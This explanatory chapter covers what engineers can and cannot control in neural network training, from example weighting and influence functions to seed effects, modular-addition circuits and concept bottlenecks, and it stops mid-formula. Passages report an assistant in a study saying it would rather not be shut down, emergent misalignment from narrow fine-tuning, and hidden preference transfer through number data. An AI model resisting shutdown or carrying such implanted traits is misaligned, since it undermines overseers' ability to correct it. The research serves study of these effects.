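In the removal firm's case of two identical jobs that took 3 and 5 hours, counting the slower job three times as much permanently moved the prediction from 4 to 4.5 hours. The model could not fit both records, so the example weights determined the compromise between them. When a model can fit every record, no compromise is needed, and the effect of weighting may be temporary.

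Two examples are enough to show this. One has the input −1 and belongs to the negative class, and the other has the input +1 and belongs to the positive class. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, gives an input x the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

of being positive. The model has two weights, the slope a and the offset b. Its decision threshold, where the probability is exactly one half, lies at −b/a. If the positive example counts ten times as much as the negative one, the loss is

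ln(1 + e^−(a − b)) + 10 ln(1 + e^−(a + b))

Starting from a = b = 0, the gradient is −5.5 for the slope and −4.5 for the offset. Whatever the step size, the threshold after one step is −4.5/5.5, or about −0.82. The model then classifies an input of −0.5 as positive, although it is much closer to the negative example. An engineer would want this kind of effect from a weight of ten. With equal example weights, the threshold would be 0 at every step.

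Further training undoes it. The table gives approximate values for a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Slope a | Offset b | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.82 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.11 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 | 6.44 | 1.16 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 8.75 | 1.15 | −0.13 |
| 160,000 | 11.5 | 1.15 | −0.10 |

Late in training, the negative example pushes the offset down in proportion to e^(b − a), and the positive example pushes it up in proportion to 10e^(−a − b). The two balance when e^(2b) = 10, so the offset settles near ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. Both examples push the slope up, because the model already classifies them correctly and a steeper curve raises the probability it assigns to each correct answer. The slope therefore keeps growing while the offset stays nearly constant, and the threshold slowly moves back toward 0. Moving the threshold from −0.10 to −0.05 would take about 16 billion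 steps.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result behind this. They considered data that a weighted sum can separate perfectly into two classes. With the logistic loss and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are equal to

ŵ ln t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the boundary and the nearest examples. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. Only the positions of the examples determine ŵ, so how much each one counts can affect nothing except the remainder, and ln t eventually outgrows that. In the two-point case ŵ has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, and putting the 10 to 1 ratio into their formula for the remainder gives the offset of ½ ln 10. The theorem is specific to gradient descent, and they note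 that other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different boundary.

The theorem covers weighted sums, so it left open whether deep networks behave the same way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They used 5,000 of each and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The ratio strongly affected the results early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network classified as dogs. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, as did 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random seed. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine seeds, so the two are not strictly comparable, but by the end of training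 the example weights seem to have affected the labels no more than the random seed did.

The effect of weighting also wore off when Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5 per cent of the photographs, because the networks could still fit every label. The same happened in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to detect whether two sentences had the same meaning, but it took more than 100 passes through the data, and engineers usually stop after three or four. Stopping early is therefore one way to keep the effect. Removing examples also works. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often even after long training, and weighting the examples did not correct for the imbalance.

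A penalty on the squares of the weights restores some of the effect, because it stops the slope from growing without limit. In the two-point case, adding 0.05 × (a² + b²) to the loss holds the threshold at about −0.30, and a penalty a tenth as strong holds it at about −0.20. Both cases use the same ten-to-one ratio, so an engineer who wants a particular threshold has to adjust the ratio and the penalty together, although the penalty has no obvious connection with how much an example should count. Byrd and Lipton called this consequence perplexing. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also restored some of the effect, though they could not determine why. Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random and does nothing to keep weights small, did not restore it.

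Later work supports the finding and narrows it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the effect fades, based on the margins that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training length is limited, the effect of example weights depends on how they change the margin and how well they correct for differences between the training data and the data the model will be used on.

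Mixture proportions still matter in language models. The next token in ordinary text is often impossible to predict with certainty, so a model can't drive its loss to zero on trillions of tokens, and pretraining usually stops after a pass or two. The examples therefore remain in conflict, as the 3-hour and 5-hour jobs were. Example weights are more likely to lose their effect during long fine-tuning on a small dataset.

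### Tracing an answer back to its examples

If people could tell which examples caused which behaviour, they could choose data for its effects. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train again and compare, but this costs a full training run per example. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. The influence of a training example z on some measurement f, such as the probability of a certain answer, is

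−∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f is the gradient of the measurement. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how each slope of the total loss changes as each weight changes. The formula estimates how the best weights would shift if z counted slightly more, and how that shift would change f.

Suppose the removal firm's model is a single number, the estimated time for a kind of job that took 3 hours once and 5 hours another time. The best estimate is 4 hours. With squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the 5-hour record is 4 − 5 = −1, so the record's influence on the estimate is 1. Adding a second copy of the record to a set of two raises its weight in the average by ½, so the predicted increase is 0.5 hours. The true increase is 0.33 hours, since the average of 3, 5 and 5 is 4.33. With a thousand records, the predicted and true increases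 would be almost identical.

A large network violates the formula's assumptions because its loss has no single lowest point and training stops before reaching a minimum. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpreted the result differently, as how the weights would change if one example counted more while a penalty kept the weights and outputs close to their current values. They also had to approximate H, which for a model with 52 billion weights would have 52 billion rows and as many columns.

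With these changes, they applied the method to four language models of up to 52 billion weights, and searched at least 10 million training sequences for most of their analyses. In one test, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to go on existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential sequences only shared phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top 20 included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew not to leave, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar passages and not from planning.

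Influence was also spread across many sequences. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence made an answer about 2.7 times as probable. No sequence reached 1 for any of the eight answers plotted, and few reached even 0.1. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. If these estimates are right, deleting one document will seldom change what a model says, and people influence its answers mostly through large bodies of text. Unexpectedly, a sequence had much influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer.

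Researchers have disagreed for years about how far to trust such estimates. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks and often wrong for deep ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor performance in most of its tests. Grosse and colleagues checked their method against the penalised question they had substituted, and did not claim to have shown how well that question captures real training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, likewise treats them as measuring how a model responds to extra weight on a sentence, not as predicting what would happen if it were trained without that sentence.

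Removing a training example has no single true effect, because training on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, point out that an example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose measuring how an example changes the whole spread of models that training might produce. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The usual measure would have missed the second effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues also showed that influence functions approximate the long-run result of following an example's effect through every step of training, which may explain why these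 functions work outside the conditions they were designed for.

Measuring the effect of removing examples directly takes many training runs. To average out chance, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs of a small language model to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples. The effect on a single, specific run is easier to predict. *MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight given to each example, through the entire training procedure. When random 1 per cent subsets were removed from the instruction data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, its predictions of the new test losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing such a derivative takes about as much compute as the training itself, but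 doing it once gives predictions for every possible subset.

Sindlinger and colleagues also used their filtered models to test influence functions. They took the answers that a model got right only when the relevant sentences had been in its training data, and looked for those sentences among the ten with the highest influence. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten was 86 per cent for one construction with "there", about 50 per cent for two other grammatical patterns, and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts it was at most 35 per cent. Of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent named only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19 per cent named both. Some of the sentences naming only one may have helped the model, since for rarer names the filter had removed those too. The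 models were small, and each came from a single random seed. On this evidence, influence functions are useful for finding training sentences that might matter, but much less reliable for predicting what removing them would do.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Sometimes people choose every training example and still fail to anticipate what the model will learn. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning language models on programming tasks whose answers contained insecure code. The models then gave answers contrary to their developers' intentions on quite different subjects, such as power, harm and society, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with forbidden requests, because the fine-tuned models may still refuse direct requests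 for harm. Other researchers got the same kind of result in three families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

An obvious explanation is that harmful examples teach a model to be harmful in general. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested this by fine-tuning models on two datasets with no harmful content, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. Each fine-tuned model gave 150 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from the original work. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

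| Fine-tuning data | Coherent answers | Misaligned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had found 4.01 per cent, so harmless data did about as much damage by this measure. The figures come from separate experiments and depend on where the researchers set the cut-offs. Still, the result weakens the idea that misalignment spreads from malice in the data. It also makes choosing data harder, because screening for harmful examples would not have caught either set.

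People may be able to learn to predict these effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal values on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment while fitting the training data equally well. Other groups are working on ways to prevent the effect during fine-tuning.

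In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour from training data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned only on the teacher's numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used the same design to find out when this happens. They discarded any teacher output that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples for each dataset. The student never received the instruction about animals. The researchers asked it 50 different questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

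The result depended heavily on a setting that has nothing to do with animals. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For each table of weights W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α controls the size of the change. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

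When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning at LoRA rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. They suggest that at some ranks the small set of weights LoRA adds cannot match the teacher's choice of digits without also reproducing some of the bias behind it.

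The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the student with a system prompt that described it as ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that same prompt, compared with 0.9 per cent under Qwen's own prompt. In a student trained with Qwen's prompt, switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the preference.

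Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artefact and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their results also show that it is more common in openly available models than Cloud and colleagues had found, since preferences for several animals fail to transfer at rank 8 but do transfer at higher ranks. It is uncertain whether their explanation covers every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They fine-tuned these through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights.

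## What training settles without anyone choosing it

An engineer can repeat a training run with the same architecture, data, loss function and hyperparameters and still get different weights if the random seed changes. Comparing such runs can show what the human choices left open. Some differences have no effect on anything the network does, while others change its answers or how it computes them.

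### Different weights for the same rule

Many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. The simplest way to turn one set into another is to swap two hidden units along with their connections. Say the removal firm has a network with two hidden units. The first takes in 1 × flights and 0 × rooms and feeds the output through a weight of 2. The second takes in 0 × flights and 1 × rooms and feeds the output through a weight of 1. Swapping the two units changes all six weights in the list, but the network still computes 2 × flights + rooms. The units in a layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways. For 512 units, that number has 1,167 digits.

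If a hidden unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into it and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged. In the removal firm's earlier network, the hidden unit started with incoming weights of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and it would have given the same predictions with incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. A penalty on the squares of the weights removes this freedom, because it is lowest for the version of that unit with incoming weights of about 0.59 and an outgoing weight of about 0.84. The penalty is the same for every ordering of the hidden units, since reordering them doesn't change the sum of squares.

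The number of possible weight settings therefore exaggerates how much people leave undetermined. Users and engineers have no reason to care about the choice of seed if it changes only the order of the hidden units, but they do if it changes the model's answers.

### Alike on the usual test, different elsewhere

The removal firm had this problem when every flight in its records had 14 steps, because several rules then fitted equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models the engineer gets depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

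One example from D'Amour and colleagues has only two adjustable numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. At the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would have the disease if D is 10, but only about 1.5 per cent if D is 1. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

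They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained weights, varying the seed and how they drew the new starting weights. On ImageNet, the usual test, the copies of each network were almost equally accurate. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check how particular changes in the input affect a model. Some used heavily distorted ImageNet pictures, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

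| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies' accuracy varied far more on pixelated pictures than on normal ones, but only slightly more when the brightness changed. A copy's accuracy on the usual test did little or nothing to predict its accuracy on the distorted pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet pictures, despite nearly identical overall accuracy, and for about half of the ObjectNet pictures.

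Medical networks had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

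The seed also affected how much language models relied on stereotypes. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone in a particular profession, and other clues settled the answer. Changing the pronoun should not affect the answer of a model that ignores gender stereotypes. But the effect of the pronoun tended to follow the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.26 in one model and up to 0.51 in others.

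An engineer who knows about a weakness like this can test for it and keep the best training run, which is control by selection. D'Amour and colleagues think that steering training towards the desired behaviour need not lower ordinary accuracy. But someone has to think of the right test first. If no one had tried the fifth camera, the hospital would have got whichever behaviour the seed produced.

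### Fifty runs of small language models

The seed seems to affect a language model's individual answers more than its overall ability. The best evidence is from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights and how the software shuffled and packed the text into training sequences.

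Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at each model size. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, fell well outside the normal range, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. The researchers trained small classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information off the models' internal values. Models with different seeds contained similar amounts of this information and acquired it at similar points in training.

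Individual answers varied much more. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four options, this means two models gave the same answer about 62 per cent of the time, assuming they chose each option equally often. Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. These models are small and often wrong, so some of the disagreement at the end may come from guessing. The study can't show how much seeds matter for a model the size of Beam, which has over a thousand times as many weights as the largest model tested.

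### How one network learned to add

Two networks can also agree on every answer but reach those answers in different ways. Researchers can tell only by working out what the weights do, which they have done most fully for small networks that learn arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

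They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the input, in proportions that it computes from the input. This one had a single layer with 512 hidden units, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37.

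1. It places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The point's coordinates are cos(wn) and sin(wn). The network uses five such circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each circle, it adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. Attention and the hidden units do this by multiplying coordinates:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

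   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It compares the result with every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the final weights can compute the score for c with an ordinary weighted sum. The network then adds up the scores from the five circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

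On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 lies 44/113 of the way round, and 50 lies 22/113 of the way round. The sum is 66/113, which is where 37 lies, so 37 scores 1. But 45 lies only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. The other circles separate the two numbers. With frequency 35, for instance, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

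Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. It fitted the individual hidden units less well, since 79 of the 512 did not closely follow a single frequency.

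No one programmed trigonometry or a circle into this network. The researchers did influence the outcome through regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without it, their networks memorised the training pairs and never learned to add new ones. But the penalty did not specify a circle, and nobody picked the five frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number of frequencies in networks of this kind at three to eight.

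### The Clock and the Pizza

Training can also produce methods other than the one Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called that method the Clock and found another, the Pizza, in very similar networks that learned to add modulo 59.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies at

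cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the average is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The score for an answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b and is zero when they are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. When the researchers limited one Pizza network to a single circle, it was right 32.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

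The "attention rate", a setting with no obvious connection to arithmetic, determined which method the network learned. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore introduced a rate that could be varied from 1, where the network had normal attention, to 0, where it combined its inputs in constant proportions. Low rates led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that came at a higher rate in wider networks. Researchers can now use the attention rate to choose between the two methods, but they discovered its effect only by training many networks and analysing them afterwards.

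Clock and Pizza networks can both be right every time, so checking their answers cannot distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match. The Clock would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate Pizza network, but a wrong account of its workings. When researchers isolated a circle in one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in output scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

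Most of the networks did not fit either description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer networks placed numbers on clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers did. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

Some of this variety may come from how researchers describe networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the different solutions share one algorithm at a more abstract level. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already extended the idea of composing rotations to other operations, such as combining two shuffles of a set of objects.

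The algorithm a network appears to have learned can depend heavily on the method of analysis. Earlier studies found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number used every frequency at once, and seemed to follow a messier algorithm than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, a few frequencies stand out, because the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

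### The same picture from different networks

How a network works internally can affect how easily people can change it later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking a point's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others to draw the same pictures using gradient descent.

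The networks' outputs matched, but their internals were very different. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Similar changes to the network trained by gradient descent mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the internal organisation of the network trained by gradient descent a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

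These networks are tiny, and the researchers only hypothesize that large models have the same problem. Gradient descent does not always produce a tangle, since it produced the orderly circles in the addition networks. Still, the comparison shows that people may not be able to inspect and correct two networks equally well, even when their outputs are identical.

### Evidence that networks converge

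If separately trained networks end up with similar internals, the task and the data determine much of what people leave unspecified. Culcu (2025) points out in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns in the world.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they took a set of items and found each item's nearest neighbours according to each model's internal values. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. They also compared language models with vision models by giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures. Better language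 models tended to agree more with vision models.

The highest agreement scores between language and vision models were about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak agreement. They also acknowledged that pictures and text contain different information, and that researchers may make models alike by copying each other's designs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After correcting for this, they found that most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of two representations, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. So different models may largely place a picture of a cat near other pictures of cats without arranging everything they represent in the same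 way.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared weights directly in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They examined more than 1,100 models and found that, within each architecture, a few shared directions accounted for most of the variation in weights. The removal firm's models are a small example. Training from (0, 0) on different records and example weights gave (0.6, 1.2), (0.8, 1.6) and (0.9, 1.8). All three lie on one line because the weight for rooms is always twice the weight for flights.

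That line came partly from the data, since every job had one flight and two rooms, and partly from the shared starting point. Training from (1, 0) gave (1.4, 0.8), which is not on that line. The starting point also matters in the larger study, because about 500 of its models were LoRA additions to the same frozen weights, those of the language model Mistral-7B. Directions shared among these models are weaker evidence of convergence than directions shared among models with unrelated starting weights.

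Overall, the evidence that networks converge is stronger for what they represent than for how they compute with it. The language models in the seed study contained similar linguistic information but often gave different answers, and the Clock and Pizza networks used similar circles in different ways. Where networks do converge, people who choose the data and the task have more influence over the internals than the number of possible weights would suggest, though they may still be unable to predict what the networks will converge on.

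### Why knowing every step is not enough

Even when researchers have the code, the data, the seed and every intermediate value of the weights, they often can't explain why a training run went as it did. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity, to distinguish it from the difficulty of understanding a finished model. They trace it to sensitivity to the starting weights and the data, and to feedback between the weights during training.

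Knowing each step of a process may not be enough to predict its result. The logistic map, which biologists use as a model of population size, repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Anyone can carry out each step, but few people could guess either result without doing the arithmetic.

For neural networks, Stein and Raidl concentrate on the rule for drawing the starting weights, since it usually matters more than the exact numbers drawn. They cite experiments in which changing only the range of the random draws altered the test error by up to 12 per cent, and another in which a network learned under one rule but not under a different one. They admit that it is debatable whether such a change counts as small. In one experiment with the training data, altering a single image in a way that people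 couldn't see changed a model's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images. The order of the examples matters too, and training on simple shapes before varied ones can improve the final result.

It is hard to replace these experiments with theory because each update changes the slopes that the next update depends on. For realistic networks, researchers have no shortcut like the least-squares formula, so they must run the training and generalise from what they observe.

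Engineers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate the general effects of a choice without calculating everything. Meteorologists have the further problem that they can never measure the atmosphere exactly, but engineers can already record every weight exactly, so better measurement would not help them. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing its causes would change how these systems learn.

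That may be true of individual weights, but researchers have made progress in understanding the broader course of training. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add, its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then shot up, a pattern researchers call grokking. Once they understood the circles, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. The network mostly memorised the training pairs for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built up the circular method until about pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as the penalty on large weights removed what it had memorised, so an engineer who watched only the test score would have missed most of the learning.

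Nanda and colleagues explained the jump only after it happened, and could not have predicted when it would occur. Prediction was also limited in the language models. Statistics of the weights showed that the two unusual runs had gone off course long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy from such statistics.

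## Attempts to choose the internal workings directly

Some researchers try to decide in advance what will form inside a network, rather than predict it or discover it afterwards. They may specify the quantities that hidden units should measure, limit which weights an example can change, or remove an unwanted pattern from the network's internal values. These methods are more direct than choosing data or an architecture, but nobody has to pick weights one at a time.

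### Naming what hidden units measure

In a concept bottleneck model, people define what each unit in one layer measures, whereas no one defined what the hidden unit measured in the removal firm's network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave one layer of a network one unit for each concept on a list, and trained each unit to match people's labels for its concept. The later layers computed the answer from those units alone. If g predicts the concepts from an input x, and f turns those predictions into an answer, the model computes f(g(x)).

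They tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis and the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. They also tried it on 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 concepts such as the colour of the wings. Engineers can train g and f one at a time, or train them jointly to reduce

task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how strictly the units must match their labels.

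| Training method | Typical error in X-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| f learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| f learns from g's predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Naming the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. It also required training data labeled for every concept. But a doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value and get a new grade. Replacing two of the predicted concept values with the true ones cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

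Such corrections work only if each unit measures the concept it is labeled with. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, joint training produced units that matched their concepts less well, and replacing the units' values with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

Later researchers found that a unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, because units give graded values, such as 0.02 or 0.2, instead of a plain no. Suppose a model must say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". With plain yes-or-no answers, the other eight digits all look the same, so the model can't be right more than 60 per cent of the time if every digit is equally common. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes experiments on this task which showed that graded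 values carry extra information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports good performance even on a task where both concepts were independent of the answer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this "task leakage" by the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

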